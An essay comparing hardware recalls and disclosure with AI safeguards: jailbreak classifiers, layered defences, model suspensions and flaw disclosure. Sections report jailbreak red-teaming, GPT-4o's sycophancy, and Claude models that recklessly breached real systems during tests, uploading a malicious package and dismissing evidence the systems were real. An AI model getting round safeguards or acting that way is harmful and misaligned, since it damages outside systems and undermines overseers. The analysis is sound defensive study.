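Classifiers that filter a model's input and output can catch harmful requests that the model's training failed to make it refuse. They are unlikely to work if they only look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

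Limited permissions reduce the damage after every filter has failed. David C recommends a rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A model that reads email from strangers would then be unable to send money or delete files. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so clever wording can't override it. The drawback is that many people want an assistant because it can read their email and act on it.

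Requiring human approval for some actions lets the agent keep more of its abilities. Atlas asks for confirmation before steps such as buying something or sending an email. This safeguard only works if the user reads each request carefully, which becomes less likely as the number of requests grows.

Human approval also works only if someone is there to review the action. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested models that judged whether an agent's proposed actions were safe, and one of them referred 47 of 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer. That model missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if we assume the reviewer would have stopped all 47, but 9.8% if nobody was there to review them.

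Developers can monitor accounts for patterns across many requests. An attacker usually has to refine an attack, so a series of failed attempts can warn the developer before one succeeds. The developer can suspend a customer who keeps trying to get forbidden material. Monitoring is less useful against prompt injection, because the person who plants the injected text may not have an account.

Nearly all of these measures depend on the developer or a trusted business running the system, because anyone who runs downloaded weights can switch off the filters and monitoring.

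### What classifiers have achieved

The most detailed public results come from Anthropic and concern jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to word a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, used models to generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on them. One classifier checked the user's input and another checked the answer as the model wrote it.

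In automated tests with jailbreaks that the classifiers hadn't seen, the model refused more than 95% of attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also refused an extra 0.38% of real users' requests and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Anthropic had also tested an earlier prototype against human attackers. It invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a dangerous subject, and offered up to $15,000. They spent more than 3,000 hours without finding one, though they did extract some harmful information. The prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use, while the later version resisted attack without this problem.

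One apparent success happened because a software mistake let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. As with Claude's serving bugs, the fault was in the surrounding software, so tests of the classifier alone would have missed it.

The two classifiers looked at the question and the answer separately, so an attacker could make each look harmless by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced an "exchange" classifier that reads them together. Later versions save computing power by running a simple check on every exchange and one that takes more computing only on suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the simple check is a probe, a small calculation on numbers the protected model already produces as it works.

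| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% |

A serious jailbreak here means one that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The final system refused about one in 2,000 real requests. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the rate of false refusals could be lower.

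The newest system is much cheaper to run than the older one. If the older system cost about as much as the one Sharma and colleagues measured, the newest would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model. The gain in security is less certain because the testers found so few serious jailbreaks. At the older system's rate, they would have expected about four in the final test, but would still have found one or none by chance about one time in nine. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

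No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the two-stage version without a probe either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

An attack that gets through may still make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between those scores is a reason for caution, because an attacker can keep looking for a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

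### How much protection three layers give

The case for layers depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three will miss

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1% of attacks. But if all three miss the same attacks, the second and third layers add nothing and 10% get through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth".

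In Yang's experiment, two language models each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. So when one model missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time.

Pairing one of the models with fixed rules that searched for suspicious text worked better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either model, but the rules and the model together missed only 1.3%, about the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

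Yang expresses such results as an equivalent number of independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

Here $P$ is the share of attacks that every layer misses, and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two models, $\ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105$ is about 1.3, so the second model added the equivalent of roughly a third of an independent layer. Across all the pairs, two models were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, and the rules plus one model were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1.

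The same half-and-half pattern would change the three-layer example a great deal:

| How the three layers fail | Calculation | Attacks that get through, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% × 10% × 10% | 1,000 |
| Two similar layers and one independent layer | 10% × 50% × 10% | 5,000 |
| Each later layer misses half of what reaches it | 10% × 50% × 50% | 25,000 |
| All together | 10% × 100% × 100% | 100,000 |

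The evidence supports a view between the two extremes, in which layers share many failures if they work in similar ways and fewer if they work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a small classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers.

Buying better models may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that the errors of more accurate models overlap more. Yang found a similar problem with rules, where an extra set cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a stack of three models had missed.

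Yang didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence, and avoided claiming that the rules and the models were fully independent. The rules missed 53% of the actions in a set they hadn't been written for.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) did use such attackers in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small open-weight model. Wherever the data were clear enough to tell, estimates based on testing the safeguards separately understated how many attacks would get through the whole stack. Much of the overlap in the safeguards' failures arose because some harmful requests were easy to get answered whatever the defence.

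Alotaibi and Ahmed's results also show that how well a safeguard works depends heavily on the attacker. One safeguard, a model trained to recognise harmful text, cut the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%. A different attack with a thirtieth of the search effort succeeded 19% of the time. A probe that was good at telling ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones blocked none of the adapted attacks. This is much worse than Anthropic's result, but Alotaibi and Ahmed used a simpler probe on a much weaker model.

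False alarms also add up across layers, because any single layer can refuse a request. Three layers that each wrongly refuse 1% of requests could together wrongly refuse up to 3%. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, separate tests predicted that 60% of harmless requests would fail, but 83% did.

Repeated attempts also weaken the defence. Bengio and colleagues report a 50% chance of success in ten attempts, which would require only about a 7% chance per attempt if the attempts were independent. Account monitoring can help by stopping the attacker after three or four tries, even if it never detects that any single request is harmful.

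### How far the comparison with Spectre goes

Spectre helps explain why prompt injection persists, because both come from features that people want. Processors are fast because they execute instructions before it is clear whether they are needed, and language models are flexible because they can respond to almost any text. Removing either feature would remove much of the product's value, so defenders accept some loss of speed or flexibility and some remaining risk. Both histories also suggest that developers should plan for new variants rather than treat the latest defence as final.

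Defences for chips and AI models differ in what they block. A Spectre mitigation acts on a defined mechanism, such as one kind of prediction at a particular moment, so engineers can state the conditions it depends on and look for cases where they don't hold. When Trujillo and Yan broke one such mitigation, they identified the false assumption and the exact gap, and AMD could write a patch that didn't depend on recognising the attacker's program.

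A classifier estimates whether text resembles the harmful examples it learned from. Its developer can measure how often it fails on a test set, but can't list all the inputs it will misclassify. Training it on a successful attack may stop similar ones, but nobody can say in advance how similar an attack must be for this to work.

The two kinds of mitigation also affect users differently. A Spectre mitigation makes many programs a little slower, but they still produce the right results. A classifier may barely affect most users but completely refuse a few who have done nothing wrong, such as a chemist with an unusual question. The developer can reduce those refusals by making the classifier less strict, but this lets more attacks through.

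Limited permissions are closer to a chip defence than classifiers are. If an agent's software gives it no way to send email, a hidden instruction to send email will fail however the attacker words it. The Secure Enclave protects an iPhone's keys in much the same way, by keeping them out of reach of the main processor, which an attacker may control. The software that limits an agent's permissions can have bugs, but programmers can find and fix them as they would in any other software.

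## Withdrawing a chip or a model from use

A mitigation leaves the flawed product in use. If the remaining danger is too great, or customers no longer trust the product, the maker can withdraw it, or a government can order the maker to. Intel faced this decision with its chips in 1994, 2011 and 2024, and handled it differently each time. In 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to take two models offline for almost three weeks, and OpenAI retired a model that some of its users were deeply attached to.

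### The Pentium division bug, 1994

In June 1994, Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed inconsistencies in some calculations with prime numbers. He had recently added a Pentium computer to the machines he was using. It took him until October to rule out other causes, such as a mistake in his own program.

The Pentium's division fault came from errors in a lookup table on the chip. To divide faster than its predecessor, the Pentium worked out two bits of the answer at a time, using the table at each step. Of the table's 2,048 cells, 1,066 should have held a number from −2 to 2. Five of these should have held 2 but held 0, because their values never reached the equipment that made the pattern for the factory.

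Most divisions never used those five cells. The best-known one that did was 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.33382045… |
| Flawed Pentium's answer | 1.33373907… |

Multiplying the wrong answer by 3,145,727 gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too low. This error was close to the worst case, since most errors appeared only in the ninth or tenth significant digit.

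These Pentiums had no updatable microcode, so Intel could not send out a correction, but programmers could work around the fault. Before each division, a program checked whether the divisor might lead to a bad cell, as about 5 in every 1,024 did. If so, the program multiplied both numbers by 15/16, which avoided the bad cells without changing the answer. The average division then took about 50 clock cycles instead of 40. Most programs divide so rarely that they slowed by 1% or less, although a program that did only risky divisions would have taken twice as long.

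The workaround required few resources, but it protected only the programs that included it. Many software companies relied on code libraries they did not control.

Intel had reportedly found the bug by June 1994 and begun correcting the design without telling customers. Thomas Nicely reported it to the company on 24 October and emailed other academics six days later. After the press covered the bug in November, Intel said most people would never notice it and offered new chips only to owners who could show that it affected them.

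Intel estimated that the flawed Pentium would give an average spreadsheet user a wrong answer once in 27,000 years. IBM estimated once in 24 days, because it assumed that people did far more divisions and used numbers more likely to trigger the bug. IBM then stopped selling computers with the chip. Some people questioned IBM's motives because it made a competing processor, but corporate customers began to demand replacements. On 20 December, Intel agreed to replace any flawed Pentium on request. It took a $475 million charge for the replacements and written-off stock.

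Intel was probably right that few people would be harmed. But the wrong answers looked just like right ones, so an engineer had no easy way to tell whether an old calculation was sound. It was unreasonable to make owners prove they needed a new chip when the fault was so hard to notice. Andy Grove, Intel's chief executive, later conceded that the company should not have presumed to tell people what to worry about.

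### A recall within weeks, 2011

Intel acted much faster in January 2011, when it found a design error in its 6 Series chipset, which connected the company's new processors to disks and other devices. Four of the chipset's six disk ports could wear out, so a computer might work normally when new and lose contact with a disk months or years later. The processors were unaffected.

Computers with the chipset had been on sale only since 9 January. On 31 January, Intel announced that it had stopped shipments and corrected the circuit, and that it would take back the affected chips. It estimated that repairs and replacements would cost $700 million and that it would lose about $300 million in sales that quarter. It expected to begin delivering corrected chips in late February and return to full production in April.

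No software could stop the circuit from wearing out, but the fault didn't affect the other two disk ports. About a week after the announcement, Intel began shipping the flawed chipset again to computer makers that promised to use it only in machines that didn't need the bad ports. This partial withdrawal was a sensible compromise, because many laptops have only one or two disks.

The chipset had been on sale for only three weeks, but the estimated repair bill was larger than the Pentium charge. This was partly because computer makers solder a chipset to the main board, so replacing the chip usually meant replacing the whole board. Waiting to withdraw the chipset would have put the flawed part in many more computers.

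### Damage that microcode couldn't undo, 2024

Intel did not recall its 13th- and 14th-generation Core desktop processors, even though some were suffering permanent damage. Owners had complained for months about crashes, especially in games. In July 2024, Intel announced that faulty microcode was making some processors request too much voltage.

In September, Intel traced the damage to a circuit that helps time the processor's operations. High voltage and temperature made the circuit age too quickly. As it aged, the processor needed more voltage to run reliably and could eventually become unstable at its normal settings. Intel called this "Vmin shift", after the minimum voltage a processor needs.

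Intel issued a series of microcode updates, which owners had to get through new firmware from their motherboard's maker. The August update limited the processor to requesting at most 1.55 volts, and a September update addressed high voltage requests when the machine was idle or lightly loaded. Intel said the updates had little effect on speed in most tests.

The updates were close to a repair for undamaged processors, because they corrected the microcode that caused the damage, but they could not restore circuits that had already aged. Intel therefore added two years to the usual three-year warranty and offered to replace chips that showed symptoms.

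Owners of healthy chips that didn't crash could keep them, and Intel avoided replacing many chips that would never fail. But owners had to recognise the problem first, which was hard because a game, a graphics card or Windows could also cause crashes. Anyone who never heard about the updates could keep damaging the processor just by using it. The longer warranty gave these owners more time to discover the damage but didn't prevent it.

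### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that look for flaws in their own software.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed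 online.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

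The worldwide shutdown was intentional. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the order would take the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It said perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical evidence.

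Anthropic's later tests strengthened this argument. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do this too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but some outsiders reached similar conclusions. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and said the prompts suited defensive work.

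The government still had some reason for caution. A successful jailbreak of Fable 5 could matter more than the same jailbreak of a weaker model, because Fable 5 had the same abilities as Mythos 5 behind its safeguards. Someone might also have been able to take the method further than the first demonstration did. But a person close to Anthropic told Freifeld and Shepardson that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before release.

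### What it took to bring the models back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and its technical staff met officials almost every day. A US official told Axios that the company first wanted to prove it had already solved the problem. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, judged Anthropic's changes insufficient and asked for more.

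Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5's users get an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8, and a notice explaining the switch. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

On 26 June, the government allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), credits Anthropic's work with "significant progress". According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The order had therefore barred some of Anthropic's staff for two weeks from the models the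 company was trying to fix.

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after his department reassessed the risk of diversion. Fable 5 returned the next day.

The main public fix, the classifier, was therefore a mitigation. It examines what people ask, whatever their nationality, whereas the order's legal grounds concerned who could use the models. Anthropic could presumably have added it while the models stayed online, as it does with other safeguard updates. The suspension did pressure the company to act quickly, and it kept the technique out of use in the meantime. Whether that was worth three weeks offline depends mostly on how dangerous the technique was, and the public evidence suggests it was not very dangerous.

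### Customers and allies who lost access

About 200 organisations had received an earlier version, Mythos Preview, and some kept it after the shutdown. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, names the industrial security company Dragos and the network company Cisco among those that did.

Others lost a tool they were already using. SC Media UK reports that Legion, a legal AI company, sued the government on 23 June because the order had cut off its developers in Canada. A lawyer interviewed for the article pointed out that export controls on computer chips usually set out the restrictions in advance, which gives businesses time to prepare.

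Allied governments faced a bigger problem because they could not settle the matter with Anthropic. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes how the European Union had to negotiate with the White House for access to an American company's product. According to Tom's Hardware, France cited the episode when it announced plans to replace the US data company Palantir with a domestic supplier.

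After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international partners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that such models can help cyber defenders around the world. Allies may now hesitate to base their cyber defences on a model that the US government can switch off overnight.

A week before the order, the US government issued a memorandum on AI and national security that directed agencies to ensure no company could disable an AI system they depended on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government then made Anthropic disable a system that US allies depended on.

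### The retirement of GPT-4o

Developers retire most models because they have newer ones. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, this could have been several hundred thousand people.

OpenAI had tried to retire GPT-4o once before, when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back for paying customers within days because so many complained. Some said they needed more time to move their work to another model. Others preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and some thought of it as a companion. The 2026 announcement brought new protests and petitions.

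OpenAI had rolled back a sycophantic update to this model in April 2025. By the time OpenAI retired it, the company faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, presents the retirement as a response to those harms. OpenAI gave low use as its reason. The lawsuits may also have influenced the decision, but their timing doesn't prove that they did.

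If emotional dependence was part of the harm, withdrawing the model was the obvious remedy but also a risk, because the people it affected most were likely to be the most upset by losing it. Two weeks gave them little time to adjust, but a longer delay would have prolonged whatever harm the model was doing. Chip recalls don't raise this problem, since the owner of a flawed Pentium was happy to have a working one instead.

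### Who can order a withdrawal

Intel and OpenAI chose to withdraw their products, while the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its model. The government used powers that Congress had written for exports, and lawyers doubted that those powers applied.

One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against supplying military intelligence services in certain countries. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, and Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

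Within a week, members of Congress questioned the new use of export controls in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The lack of a required review made the order quick to issue, but it also meant that nobody had to weigh the risk to allied defenders before the models went offline.

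The European Union has a power written for the purpose. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to do any of the following:

- comply with its obligations under the Act
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

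The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A provider that ignores what the article calls a "request" can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

The article requires serious and substantiated concern for mitigation measures but, oddly, doesn't repeat this condition for recall. All three kinds of request must be "necessary and appropriate", so a provider could still argue that a recall was excessive when mitigation would be enough.

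Congress has no equivalent law yet. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals as they stood in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Sponsor or status | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
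| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models |

Any of these would give a future suspension a firmer legal basis than export controls did. A law would also need to cover what happens afterwards, including how a developer shows that it has fixed the flaw and how soon the government must respond. In June, Anthropic had to work this out with several agencies while its customers waited.

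### What an order can do about downloaded weights

An order like the one of 12 June works because the developer can switch off its servers. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, people who had already downloaded it could have kept using it.

A government could go further than a publisher by ordering websites and cloud companies in its territory to remove the model and forbidding businesses to use it. Large companies would probably obey, which could cut off many users. A private copy on someone's own computer would be much harder to find, and the order couldn't stop people in other countries from putting the weights back online.

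Export controls are especially ill-suited to withdrawing open-weight models, because they restrict sending something abroad, and US rules have generally exempted information that its owner has already made public. Article 93 applies to open-weight models, but a provider has no way to disable copies it can't locate.

An order may also fail to remove the capability that worries the government. The models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests included Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. Foreign intelligence services could have used it throughout the suspension. The order therefore did little to keep attackers from doing the tasks in Amazon's report. It might have done more if the jailbreak had exposed abilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had.

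### Reach, speed and cost

The five cases differ most in how quickly the decision took effect and who paid for it.

| Case | What the maker withdrew or replaced | Speed | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium, 1994 | Flawed chips whose owners asked for a new one | Unconditional offer 57 days after Nicely's report | $475 million for Intel |
| 6 Series chipset, 2011 | Chips in stock and in computers already sold | About three weeks after the first computers went on sale | Intel's estimate of $700 million for repairs and $300 million in lost sales, plus delays for computer makers |
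| Core processors, 2024 | Damaged chips whose owners made a claim | Months after the first complaints | Replacements for Intel, crashes and lost time for owners |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Both models, for all users | The same evening | Almost three weeks without the models for customers and cyber defenders |
| GPT-4o, 2026 | The model in ChatGPT | About two weeks' notice | Loss of a preferred model for its remaining users |

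A chip recall is slow because somebody has to make, ship and install each replacement. The Pentium offer also depended on owners asking for a replacement, and many presumably never did. A company can withdraw a hosted model from all users in an evening and restore it almost as fast. In June, nearly all the delay came from deciding whether the fix was good enough.

A Pentium owner could keep using the old chip until the new one arrived, and Intel bore most of the cost. Anthropic's customers could not keep using the withdrawn model, so they had to adapt their work at once to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. Withdrawing a hosted model can therefore be easy for whoever orders it but disruptive for people who had no part in the decision, which makes it tempting to do too readily.

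### Harm that remains after a withdrawal

Withdrawing a product stops it from causing new harm but does not undo earlier harm. Replacing a flawed Pentium did not correct the calculations its owner had already made with it, and retiring GPT-4o could not help anyone it had already hurt.

Harm from an AI agent can also continue after the agent is withdrawn. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

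Anthropic judged that the models had misbehaved, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and dismissed evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

Switching off Mythos 5 would have prevented it from uploading another package, but the first package would have stayed in the repository until someone removed it. Anyone who had installed it would still have had to learn about the problem and clean up their computer. If an AI agent breaks into an organisation's systems, the organisation has to work out what the agent saw or changed and replace any passwords it may have obtained. The developer can often help most at that point by sharing its records of what the model did, so it should keep them even if it deletes the model.

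These intrusions also happened during tests, so withdrawing the models from customers would not have prevented them. Developers test models before and after release, including models that the public can't use. Other companies had similar trouble. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that by late August, AI models had escaped test environments and breached several organisations. To address this kind of risk, a withdrawal has to cover the developer's own use of the model, or at least any use that connects it to the outside world.

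### When to choose recall over mitigation

The case for recall is strongest when a flaw can do serious harm that users can't detect or avoid. So the Pentium bug justified replacing chips even though it was rare, while owners of the 2011 chipset had less need of a replacement if they could avoid its four bad disk ports.

The case for withdrawal also depends on what it would achieve that a mitigation would not. In 2011, Intel could find no software fix for circuits that were wearing out. In 2024, it could at least protect healthy processors with microcode, so recalling every processor would have cost a great deal and saved relatively few. In June 2026, the case for a full suspension was weak because Anthropic had a plausible mitigation within reach and other models could already do what the jailbreak had allowed.

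After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a way to score the severity of jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

1. Capability gain: how much the jailbreak adds to what people can do with existing tools.
2. Breadth: how many kinds of harmful task it works for.
3. Ease of weaponisation: how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
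4. Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first and probably on the second, if Anthropic's account is right. A shared score could help governments avoid treating a minor jailbreak as an emergency. The companies that write the framework would benefit from low scores, so someone independent should be able to check the scores.

The framework measures the danger of leaving a model online, but anyone deciding whether to recall it also has to consider the harm of taking it offline. Mythos 5's users included organisations looking for flaws in their own systems. Each week without it gave attackers with other tools more time to find those flaws first. Security researchers also feared that, to avoid another shutdown, developers might eventually remove abilities that defenders need. Moussouris thought any fix for the reported behaviour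 would make the model less useful to defenders.

A quick recall can also discourage disclosure. Amazon reported a jailbreak, and within days its business partner had lost its two best models. Another company in Amazon's position may hesitate to call the government, and a developer may be less willing to share early findings that it doesn't yet understand. Defense One (2026) reports that the open letter called for transparent enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate".

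A fixed grace period is reasonable for a flaw like this one, but it would be dangerous if attackers were already using a jailbreak against hospitals or power stations. It would then make more sense to suspend the model first and set a short deadline for reviewing the evidence, because a government can't always wait for certainty and a hosted model is easy to restore if the alarm is false.

Even an urgent suspension doesn't have to cut off everyone. The government could have let Anthropic's staff and vetted defenders keep their access from the first day, instead of restoring it for some of them two weeks later.

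## Disclosing flaws, including those that users cannot fix

Customers find out about a recall because they lose the product, but if a flawed product stays in use, they may never hear about the flaw unless the maker or whoever found it tells them. Chip makers list ordinary design errors in public errata documents, which they keep updating after release. For serious security flaws, they use coordinated disclosure, in which the companies that can fix a flaw hear about it before the public does. AI developers have copied parts of coordinated disclosure but very little of the errata practice.

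### Errata lists

Intel kept quiet about the Pentium division bug in 1994, but by the end of 1995 it was updating a public list of Pentium errata every month. It released a list for its next processor, the Pentium Pro, within days of the launch. Gwennap, in *Pentium Pro Debuts with Few Bugs*, counted 30 problems on that list, ten of which Intel had already fixed in the current revision of the chip.

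MIPS Technologies had been the first processor company to publish its errata. Several of Intel's rivals still didn't publish theirs. Cyrix said it was too small to publish lists promptly, while IBM and Motorola, which made PowerPC chips together, blamed the bureaucracy of their partnership.

Gwennap attributed the length of the Pentium list more to Intel's heavy testing and the wide range of software that ran on the chip than to poor design. But the list could still make Intel's chips look worse than those of rivals that published nothing. The first AI company to publish a full list of its models' faults would run the same risk.

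Intel's entries now have four headings, much like AMD's. One of the 37 entries in the July 2026 list for its Core Series 3 processors comes down to this:

- Problem: if the processor is colder than 5°C and one of its power supplies is below 1.25 volts, the signals that wake it from a low-power state may come at the wrong time.
- Implication: the system may hang.
- Workaround: none identified.
- Status: no fix.

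The owner can't repair this fault, but a company designing equipment for cold places can choose another processor or keep the supply voltage high enough. Intel published the list in April with 33 errata, then added one in May and three in July. An erratum normally stays on the list for as long as Intel sells the stepping.

Outsiders can also use a published erratum to write their own workaround. AMD's erratum 1474 is the timer bug that can hang a processor core after about 1,044 days. Disabling a deep sleep state prevents the hang, but some chips reach their top speed only when half their cores are in that state. According to NetBSD's *History log of /src/sys/arch/x86/x86/errata.c*, a programmer for that operating system added a workaround in October 2023, citing AMD's guide. It waits 1,000 days before disabling the sleep state, so a machine that restarts before then loses no speed.

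### Coordinated disclosure

An errata list is a poor way to announce a flaw that attackers could use straight away. *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) describes the usual alternative. Whoever discovers the flaw reports it privately to the vendor or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, where Manion worked. The vendor confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is, and develops and tests a fix. Everyone who knows about the flaw is under an embargo until the flaw and the fix are announced together.

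The flaw usually gets a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue that the research organisation MITRE manages. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) explain the accompanying records in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. One gives each affected product a standard name, so an organisation can quickly check whether it has that product. Others classify the underlying weakness and score its severity. MITRE lets some software makers issue CVE numbers for their own products but settles disputes itself.

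Manion considered disclosure between one researcher and one vendor "largely a solved problem". Disclosure is much harder when many vendors have to act, because they work at different speeds and the first to publish can expose the others' customers.

### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

The best-known case of this kind is the embargo on Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let attackers infer secrets from a processor's discarded work. MacRumors (2018) and The Gazette describe letters in which the companies gave Congress some of the dates. Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry* gives the planned publication date.

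| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, tells Intel, AMD and Arm and gives them 90 days |
| By late September 2017 | The 90 days run out, but the companies stay silent while they work on fixes |
| November 2017 | Clues begin to appear in public |
| 2 January 2018 | The Register, a technology news site, breaks the story |
| 3 January 2018 | The companies disclose the flaws, and Intel tells US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team |
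| 9 January 2018 | The date the companies had agreed on |

The chip makers couldn't fix the flaws alone, so the group that knew before the public had to include the makers of operating systems, such as Microsoft, Google and Apple. Large cloud companies also had reason to know early, because their customers share processors with strangers. Digital Trends' *Intel warned Chinese tech firms of security flaws before telling U.S. government* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Intel had warned some customers, including Chinese companies.

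None of the vendors brought in CERT/CC. At a Senate hearing in July 2018, Senator John Thune said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before 3 January. Arm's representative testified that Arm had also contacted the government before then, after telling the manufacturers that use its designs. MeriTalk (2018) reports that senators were especially angry that Huawei had known before the US government.

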